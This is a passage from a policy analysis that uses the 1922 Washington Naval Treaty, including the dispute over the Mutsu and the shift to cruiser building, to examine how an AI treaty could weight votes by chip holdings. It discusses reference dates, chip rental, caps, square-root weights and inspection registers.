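Japan objected to the method. Naval officers from the three countries compared their calculations and found no important difference in the figures, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). They disagreed about whether to count ships under construction. Hughes insisted on counting them because the United States had so many.

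By the tonnages in his plan, the United States had about 728,000 tons of finished capital ships, including old ships due for scrapping, and Japan had about 460,000, or 63% as much. Counting the Mutsu as finished raised Japan's figure to 68%, almost the 70% that its navy wanted. So the two governments could agree on every ship and still get ratios that differed by more than ten percentage points.

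Counting unfinished ships rewarded whichever country had started the most before the talks, while counting only finished ones rewarded countries for rushing ships to completion. Negotiators setting AI votes by computing power would face the same choice over chips that a state had ordered but not received.

Hughes limited both kinds of maneuver by announcing his plan without warning and basing it on the fleets as they stood that day. The Japanese navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, was "dumbfounded," according to Asada. Hughes also proposed barring countries from making hull sections, engines or guns for replacement ships before authorizing the ships. The signed treaty left this rule out, although a stock of parts could have given a country a head start when the building pause ended. Huawei's stockpile of memory similarly helped it make chips later.

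### What settled the ratio

Kato accepted 60% because he thought Japan could not afford a race with the United States. Separately from the ratio, he also got the United States and Britain to agree not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. In December 1921 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that Japan would yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific agreement that covered fortifications (Warren, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*). China might likewise accept a small share of the votes if it gained enough elsewhere in a treaty.

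The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship limits applied to the fleets that would eventually replace the existing ones, so Britain could start above its limit.

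France did badly in the negotiations. Its delegates claimed the right to build ten 35,000-ton battleships, which would have given it a fleet as strong as Japan's, but its prime minister gave way within days, as The Spectator reported. Maurer argues that France had little bargaining power because it had no major building program under way. It also could not afford one after the war, so its threat to build was not credible. Britain had no capital ships under construction either, but it won equality with the United States because it already had the largest fleet and could plausibly threaten to enlarge it.

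### The Mutsu

Hughes's plan listed the Mutsu among the ships to scrap and described it as launched, meaning afloat but unfinished. The Japanese press replied that the navy had already commissioned it, or taken it into service, according to *The Naval Ratio*, a November 1921 newspaper report in Papers Past. If so, the Mutsu belonged with the finished ships that countries could keep. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, says the navy had commissioned it only weeks before the conference and that schoolchildren's donations had helped pay for it. Another Papers Past report, from December, put it at 98% complete. Maurer writes that Japan had hurried the work to present the conference with a fait accompli.

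The Mutsu weighed 33,800 tons and carried 16-inch guns. It was one of the few ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, from which naval architects learned a great deal about armor and long-range gunnery. The original plan would have left each of the three countries with one such ship, but Japan would have two if it kept the Mutsu. This count includes Britain's Hood, although its design only partly reflected the lessons of Jutland.

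In private talks on December 12, Hughes said that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States and Britain would "have to build," according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. The three countries agreed on an exchange:

| | Added to the original plan | Scrapped in return |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The Mutsu | The older Settsu |
| United States | Two nearly finished battleships | The North Dakota and the Delaware |
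| Britain | Two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons | Four older battleships |

Total tonnage hardly changed. The American fleet grew by 25,200 tons to 525,850, the British fleet shrank by 21,500 to 558,950, and Japan's stayed at about 300,000. But the three navies together gained five modern battleships that Hughes had meant to rule out. The long-term limits also rose by 5% from those in his plan, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan.

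Japan kept its ship but lost ground in the newest class. Japan and each of its rivals would have had one post-Jutland ship, but Japan ended up with two and its rivals with three each. A state that buys chips to gain votes could likewise add to its own strength without improving its relative position if its rivals respond by buying more.

Rivals may also have their own reasons to match a purchase. In May 1922 the British minister Austen Chamberlain told Parliament that the government had "no alternative" but to build two ships if it was to maintain the ratios (Hansard (1922)). But Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had wanted new battleships anyway, partly to keep British shipyards capable of building them. Maurer concludes that Japan's stance helped the Admiralty.

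Britain and the United States also measured tonnage differently. According to a December 1921 report in Papers Past, a ship of 35,000 tons by British rules would be 37,000 by American ones. The treaty set a common standard for future ships, defining a ton as 2,240 pounds and counting each ship's weight with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel.

### The move to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 60% as much of each. France refused limits on these ships, and the treaty did not cap how many a country could build. It only barred warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers from exceeding 10,000 tons or, if new, carrying guns larger than 8 inches.

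Maurer finds that the treaty encouraged the construction of large cruisers. Japan and France built cruisers and submarines partly to make up for their smaller battle fleets. The limit on battleships does not explain all of this building, however. Britain wanted more than twice as many cruisers as the United States, but it had an empire to defend and would have wanted many under any treaty. A cap on specified AI chips could similarly push states toward processors the definition leaves out.

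Countries also improved the capital ships they kept. The treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States and Japan modernized their fleets extensively, and by the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's, although both countries had the same tonnage limit.

Extending the limits to cruisers took eight years. In 1923, the Japanese navy began preparing for another conference and firmly opposed applying the 60% ratio to smaller ships. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who had fought the ratio at Washington, had become deputy head of the naval staff. A new defense policy that reflected his views named the United States as the main enemy. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers.

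The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. It also barred the signatories from starting replacement capital ships through 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). France and Italy did not accept the new cruiser limits.

The original treaty probably still saved a great deal of money, even though its incomplete limits shifted some of the competition from battleships to cruisers. Maurer judges that the cruiser competition was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

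### How warships differ from chips

A battleship takes years to build, so a government that learned of the conference in the summer of 1921 could not start and finish one by November. At most it could speed up a ship already close to completion, as Japan did. A state with money could add chips much faster by buying them from existing owners or by attracting companies that already had them. A few months' notice of a voting formula could therefore matter more than the notice governments had before the Washington conference.

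Warships were also hard to hide. Shipyards launched them in public, and the naval officers needed only a few informal meetings to agree on the figures. Countries could not agree that quickly on how many chips China holds, because estimates of its smuggled chips are so uncertain.

Governments owned the warships and could order their navies to scrap them. Most AI chips belong to companies, which would resist losing them and might move some abroad. Company ownership might also restrain stockpiling, since a government that wanted more chips that count toward its vote would often have to persuade or pay a company to buy them.

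The treaty used tonnage to decide how large a fleet each country could keep, not how many votes it had. A country that built extra ships to improve its ratio would have had to scrap most of them afterward. The United States completed only about a tenth of the 618,000 tons it had under construction when Hughes spoke, although the treaty let each country save two hulls by converting them into aircraft carriers. By contrast, a state that bought chips to gain votes could normally keep all the chips and use them commercially. On the other hand, a larger permitted fleet directly improved a country's chances in a war, while a few more percentage points of the vote might not change any decision.

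## A fixed reference date or a cap on countable chips

A treaty could weaken the incentive to buy chips for votes by counting only the chips that states held on a fixed date. It could also limit how many chips are counted for any state, or how many votes a state can have. The example with 20 million H100-equivalents shows how well each safeguard would work. In it, state A holds 14 million, state B holds 3 million and smaller states hold the other 3 million.

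### Past dates, future dates and averages

If the treaty counts chips held on a date that has already passed, B has 15% of the votes no matter how many chips it buys afterward, even if it buys the 5.5 million more that would otherwise give it a blocking share.

This works only if B believes the date will not move. Suppose B sees a one-in-four chance that members will switch to a later date, as fishery regulators have sometimes done with control dates. A million new chips would then bring B an expected gain of 1 percentage point instead of 4. In the contest model, B would buy chips for votes alone only if it valued full control at about $1.9 trillion, rather than $470 billion. Members could make the date more credible by writing the weights into the treaty and requiring unanimity to change them, since any state that stood to lose votes could then block the change.

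If members announce a future reference date, the full incentive to stockpile remains until that date. Averaging several counts weakens the incentive, but how much depends on what the treaty averages. Suppose the world's stock is 3.2 million, 8 million and 20 million chips at three yearly counts, with every state's share constant, and B buys an extra million chips just before the last count.

| Rule | B's share of the votes |
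|---|---|
| Past date | 15.0% |
| Past date, with a one-in-four chance of a switch | 16.0% (expected) |
| Average of three yearly shares | 16.3% |
| Average of three yearly chip totals | 17.6% |
| Announced future date | 19.0% |

Averaging chip totals gives less protection than averaging shares because the stock is growing fast. The last of the three counts makes up 64% of their sum, so it largely determines the result.

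If states knew before the first count that their shares would be averaged over future years, they would still race to buy chips, but at the start of the period. A million extra chips would be a large part of a world stock of 3.2 million. If B bought them before the first count and kept them, its average share would be 26%. They would cost about $44 billion instead of $20 billion, because prices would be higher two years earlier, but B would gain 11 percentage points instead of the 4 it could gain on a single future date.

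### Borrowing chips for the count

If the treaty counts chips on a single day, states might borrow them instead of buying them. Investors already do this with company shares. A company gives the votes at a shareholder meeting to whoever owns its shares on a record date, often several weeks earlier. An investor who borrows shares over that date gets the votes, while the lender still bears any change in the share price.

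*Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) studied a year of share loans by a large American custodian bank, which holds securities for other investors. Across 6,764 record dates, the bank's loans rose by a quarter on the record date, from an average of 0.22% of a company's shares to 0.275%. Ordinary trading in the shares did not rise. Borrowers paid almost nothing extra for the votes, perhaps because many lenders did not know how to vote and were content to let someone better informed decide.

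Votes seem to cost more in close contests. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (Fos and Holderness, 2023) examined more than 100,000 record dates from 1996 to 2018. When dissident shareholders had submitted proposals, share prices fell by an average of 0.66% once the shares no longer came with a vote. Fos and Holderness interpret this drop as the price of a marginal vote. A decision on frontier AI training would resemble these disputes more than the routine approval of an auditor.

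Renting chips could be extremely cheap if a treaty counted them on a single day and credited them to the user's country. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting a million H100s for 24 hours costs about $66 million. If B rented them from A, B's share would rise to 20% and A's would fall to 65%. Renting 3.7 million would give B a blocking share for about $240 million. Buying enough new chips to do the same would cost at least $60 billion.

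B could not rent that many at the October price, because most of the chips would already have customers and A's government could forbid the deals. But even at 20 times that price, renting would be far cheaper than buying. Averaging the count over a full year would remove most of this advantage, because renting a million H100s for a year costs about $24 billion, roughly what it costs to buy them. Crediting chips to the state where they are located would also help, since a state would have to move them physically. An ownership rule would be easier to exploit, because a company could sell chips to a foreign buyer and agree to buy them back after the count.

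Inspectors could instead pick a day at random and announce it afterward. A state that rented chips for one day a year would have a 1 in 365 chance of renting them on the chosen day. This would take less work than a continuous count, but it would be effective only if nobody learned the date early.

Fos and Holderness find that in 91% of cases, American companies publicly reveal a record date only after it has passed, yet some investors find out sooner. In 2015 the chemical company DuPont faced a fight over its board and set a record date of March 17. The New York Stock Exchange told paying subscribers on March 6, and trading in DuPont shares doubled that day. The public learned the date on March 23. Fos and Holderness found little other news that could explain the jump on March 6, though a broker's downgrade may have affected trading later in the month. Governments negotiating a treaty would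 also know the date before others did, so a secret date would have to come from a lottery or from inspectors whom no government could influence.

Lending can also lead two parties to cast the same vote. Brokers sometimes lend out a client's shares and still let the client vote. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a transfer agent, a firm that keeps shareholder records, which found attempts to cast too many votes in all 341 ballots it examined. The firm named share loans as one of the three main causes. A chip-weighted vote would have the same problem if one state owned a chip, another used it, and both claimed it. A single register of serial numbers would expose the duplicate claim.

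### How quickly a count goes out of date

A fixed date works against stockpiling because chips added later don't count, but this also makes the count out of date. If the world's total stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the growth rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for quarterly chip sales, it would be 15.6 times as large after three years. The chips in a three-year-old count would then make up about 6% of the total, even if all of them still worked.

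The old chips' share depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and three more years like that would reduce the share to 4%. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, perhaps because a halt reduced demand, the share would still be 30% after three years. Sales growth shows some signs of slowing, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they could reflect a lull between chip generations.

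Old weights are a problem only if states' compute grows at different rates. Suppose the world's stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while B's tripled. After three years, B would have 26% of the world's compute but still only 15% of the votes. That gap between votes and power would undercut the main argument for weighting votes by compute.

B would also have good reason to demand a new count, and other states would know that. As the count aged, they would think a revision more likely and have more reason to buy chips in advance. A past date is therefore most credible when members expect to hold the decisive vote soon. It would be much harder to defend during a halt that lasted decades.

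### Updating the weights

Scheduled updates would keep the weights current but give states a reason to buy chips before each one. Suppose B spends $20 billion on a million extra chips and raises its share from 15% to 19% at the first count. If the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, B will need 15.6 million extra chips to keep its 19% share three years later. Buying the other 14.6 million will cost about $88 billion if prices keep falling at their recent rate.

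Updating less often would not necessarily save money. In the contest model, states spend in proportion to the value of the prize, and a count that fixes the votes for three years is worth about three times as much as one that fixes them for one year. The model does not account for chips lasting from one count to the next, so annual updates may cost somewhat more or less than estimated, depending on how quickly states replace their chips.

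A delay between the count and the vote could help more. If the weights always came from a count three years earlier, a chip bought today would add no votes for three years. A state that expected the decisive vote within two years would have no reason to buy chips to influence it. But if a state expected a long halt, it could buy a million chips and still gain the full 4 points once the count took effect.

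Members could also limit how far any share can move at one update. With a limit of one percentage point, B would reach 16% with about 240,000 extra chips and would gain nothing from buying more until the next count. This would greatly reduce the reward for a sudden rush of purchases. But a state whose real share had risen by 10 points would need ten updates to catch up.

### Caps and square roots

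A treaty could change how chips turn into votes instead of fixing the date. The simplest cap would count only each state's first 5 million chips. A cap on vote shares, like Intelsat's 40% limit, would count all chips but transfer A's votes above the limit to other states. A third design would give each state votes in proportion to the square root of its chips, so a state with four times as many chips as another would have twice as many votes.

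The table assumes that there are six smaller states with 500,000 chips each.

| Rule | A | B | Smaller states | B after buying 1 million new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| At most 5 million countable chips per state | 45.5% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| At most 40% of votes, excess shared in proportion to chips | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% |
| At most 40% of votes, excess shared equally | 40.0% | 19.3% | 40.7% | 22.9% |
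| Square roots | 38.5% | 17.8% | 43.7% | 20.0% |

Both caps remove A's reason to buy chips for votes, at least until other states catch up. Under the 40% limit, the others would need 21 million chips between them before A's purchases mattered again. But a cap can strengthen the incentive for everyone below it. The 5 million cap leaves 9 million of A's chips out of the count, so each of B's chips makes up a larger part of the total. B's next million chips would add 6 percentage points to its vote share, compared with 4 without a cap, and just over a million would give it a blocking share. Under the 40% limit with proportional sharing, B would need only about 750,000 more chips to reach a blocking share.

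Intelsat's equal sharing avoids most of this problem, because B gets the same share of A's excess however many chips B has. B's million chips then bring it 3.6 points. But small states gain a lot from equal sharing, and A would probably object to a rule that gave states with 15% of the world's chips more votes than A had.

A fixed cap on chips would also become tighter as stocks grew. If every state's holdings rose 2.5 times in a year, A and B would each be at the 5 million cap with 28.6% of the votes, and A could no longer block a proposal alone. Members could let the cap rise, for example to a quarter of the world's chips, but then A could raise its own cap by buying more. A million new chips would add 1.2 points to its vote share, almost as much as the 1.4 it would gain with no cap. To prevent this, members would have to tie the cap to other states' holdings or to a growth rate agreed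 in advance.

Square roots reduce the incentive for A and B together. B gains 2.2 points from its next million chips and A gains 0.8, a little over half of what each would gain with no limit. In the contest model with identical states, the weight from an extra chip is proportional to 1/(2√c), and each state's spending becomes

kc = V(n − 1)/(2n²).

That is half the amount under ordinary weights. Three states that each value full control at $90 billion would each spend $10 billion instead of $20 billion.

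The drawback is that the first few chips become very valuable. A state with none could buy 10,000 for $200 million and get 1% of the votes with only 0.05% of the world's compute. Dozens of governments could afford that. A treaty could require a minimum holding, but states just below it would then have an especially strong reason to buy.

Caps and square roots also reward states for dividing chips among allies. Suppose A moves 4.5 million of its chips to one of the smaller states, which always votes with it. With no limit, the two have 72.5% of the votes before and after the move. With square roots, the move raises their joint share from 46% to 50%. With the 5 million cap, their share rises from 50% to 65%. Under the 40% limit with proportional sharing, it rises from 45% to 69%, which is enough to decide every vote.

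American cloud companies could make such a transfer by building their next data centers in friendly countries, if the treaty credited chips by location. If it credited them to the home country of the owner's ultimate parent company, these data centers would still count as American. Companies would then have to sell the chips to foreign owners, which is a bigger step but still possible. Members could treat close allies as a single state, but they would have to agree on which countries were close allies.

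### Chips on order, other processors and late starters

Any reference date leaves some chips between the factory and the buyer. If B has a million on order, its share is 15% without them and 19% with them. American negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference faced this choice with half-built warships, and Japan's rush to finish the Mutsu shows the danger of counting only finished ones. Counting orders would be worse, since a buyer can order far more chips than a manufacturer can make. A reasonable compromise would be to count chips that the factory had finished and the buyer had paid for by the reference date, and records of both should exist.

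The treaty must also define which processors count. Scher and colleagues define AI chips to include other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI, but leave the details to an annex. Their draft would require monitoring of clusters with more arithmetic speed or more memory than 16 H100s. A voting formula based on H100-equivalents would count only speed, so a state that bought memory-heavy chips to run models could face inspections for hardware that gave it few votes.

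This gap may widen. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Since running existing models would stay legal during a halt, arithmetic speed would become a worse measure of what states could do with their chips. If members later changed the unit, they would shift votes between states even if no state had bought more chips.

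A fixed date would also favor early developers, as past baselines did in fishing. Members could partly answer late starters' objections by dividing some of the votes equally, as the IMF does. Suppose twelve states without chips join the eight in the example. All twenty share a fifth of the votes equally, and the rest are divided in proportion to their chip holdings on a past date. A would then have 57% of the votes, B 13%, each smaller state 3% and each newcomer 1%. The newcomers would have some say, and no state could gain votes by buying more chips. A might refuse this arrangement, because it would lose its power to decide alone.

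### Checking the count

If the reference date is in the past, inspectors cannot go back and count the chips, so they would have to rely on records. Scher and colleagues suggest collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then comparing them with what owners declare. International inspectors could check samples instead of reading every record.

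Production data would limit what all states together could plausibly claim. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group estimates sales of each chip model from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and media reports. A treaty body could ask manufacturers for exact figures. If governments together declared 25 million H100-equivalents when factories had made only 20 million, at least one government would have overstated its count.

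Production totals, however, do not show where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If nobody else claimed those chips, B could falsely declare a million of them and raise its share to 19% without pushing the declared total above production, though a request to see the chips could expose the false declaration.

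Smuggled chips would be especially awkward to count. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. China would have to admit having these chips to get votes for them. The United States might then have to decide whether to accept a count that included chips obtained by evading its own export controls.

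Inspections could settle most disputes about present holdings. The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, the country would have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were.

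The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register clusters, which looks optimistic for small ones. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow about two years for clusters of 16. The delay would have a limited effect on votes, because most of the world's AI compute is in large facilities.

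Other research also suggests that smaller data centers are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. Even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a state actively concealed it. The satellite estimate comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

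Tracking new chips should be easier, because so few companies make advanced processors or high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible but do not assess legal or commercial obstacles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also argues for following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would first need better protection, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

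*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. On-chip meters that record how much computing is done could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. But votes based on where chips are or who owns them would not need such meters, since inspectors would only have to count the chips. A formula that credited chips to the user's country would need much more information about who was running what, which is a strong practical argument against it, besides the ease of renting chips for a day.

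Small errors in the count would also do less harm to a vote than to a halt, so inspectors who count chips well enough to allocate votes fairly could still miss a cluster large enough to break the agreement. If B hid 100,000 of its 3 million chips, its vote share would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. But by Scher and colleagues' estimates, that many H100s could reach the draft's limit for a training run in under three hours.

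### One declaration for votes and limits

States have a reason to overstate their chip counts to gain votes and to understate them to avoid limits on chip use. If a treaty used separate reports for the two purposes, a state could exaggerate in one and hide chips in the other. The treaty should use a single register, so that every chip that earns votes is also open to inspection and subject to the training limits.

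With a single register, a state that claimed a million chips it didn't have would have to show them to inspectors, and a state that hid chips would lose the votes those chips carried. But a state could still cheat by declaring 100,000 worn-out chips and hiding 100,000 good ones. Its total would be correct, and it would have a secret cluster without losing any votes.

The MIRI draft could make this trick easier if members added voting to it unchanged. It treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them in secret. That rule is sensible for a halt, but in a voting formula it would let states gain votes by buying scrap. Members would have to monitor broken chips without counting them toward votes, and test at least a sample of the chips they did count.

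The draft's approach to trade would also need to change. It presumes approval for chip sales between members, which would let B gain votes by buying chips from almost anyone willing to sell. The draft lets the Executive Council limit worldwide production to prevent stockpiling, which would stop the total from growing too fast, but states could still compete for the chips that existed.

If voting weights were based on chips held at a fixed past date, states would have little voting incentive to declare chips they bought later, and they would still have a reason to hide them. Regular updates would keep rewarding disclosure, but they would also keep rewarding purchases, so no choice of date can fully achieve both aims of encouraging disclosure and discouraging stockpiling.

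Penalties offer a partial way around this. Suppose the weights are based on holdings at a past date, but a state loses ten countable chips for every hidden chip that inspectors find. If they found 100,000 in B, its countable holdings would fall from 3 million to 2 million and its vote share from 15% to 10.5%. B would have a reason to declare new chips but no added reason to buy them. The penalty would deter B only if B expected inspectors to find the cluster, and B might not care about votes if it was planning to break the agreement.

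### Weights that ignore chips

A reference date in the past makes later chip purchases irrelevant because it fixes each country's vote share permanently. Negotiators could also agree on fixed shares without counting chips at all. They would probably still look at who had the most computing power, but could also consider population, money or the need to keep a particular country in the agreement. A formula gives them a neutral-looking place to start, which might prevent some arguments, but it would cause others about which number formats to use when measuring computing power and how to treat chips in warehouses.

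The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft make counting chips unnecessary. If A and B had vetoes in the example, B would have the blocking power it would otherwise need 5.5 million more chips to get, and neither state could strengthen its veto by buying more. A state that built up its stock to win a council seat would still have to persuade the existing members, and an extra thousand chips would not automatically bring it anything.

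Equal votes would also remove the incentive to stockpile chips, though the United States would probably refuse them. Members could instead require two majorities, one of all states and one of a few named states with large AI industries. Neither count would depend on how many chips anyone held that year.

The main loss would be the reward for declaring chips, but a treaty can offer a different one. The MIRI draft would let owners keep running existing models on declared chips, and would make any cluster above the size limit illegal unless it was in a declared facility. At October's prices, an H100 rented out all year would earn about $24,000 before costs. In the contest model, the votes from B's next chip would be worth that much only if B valued full control at more than $560 billion. For most owners, the right to use a chip openly would be a better reason to declare it than the votes it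 brought their government.
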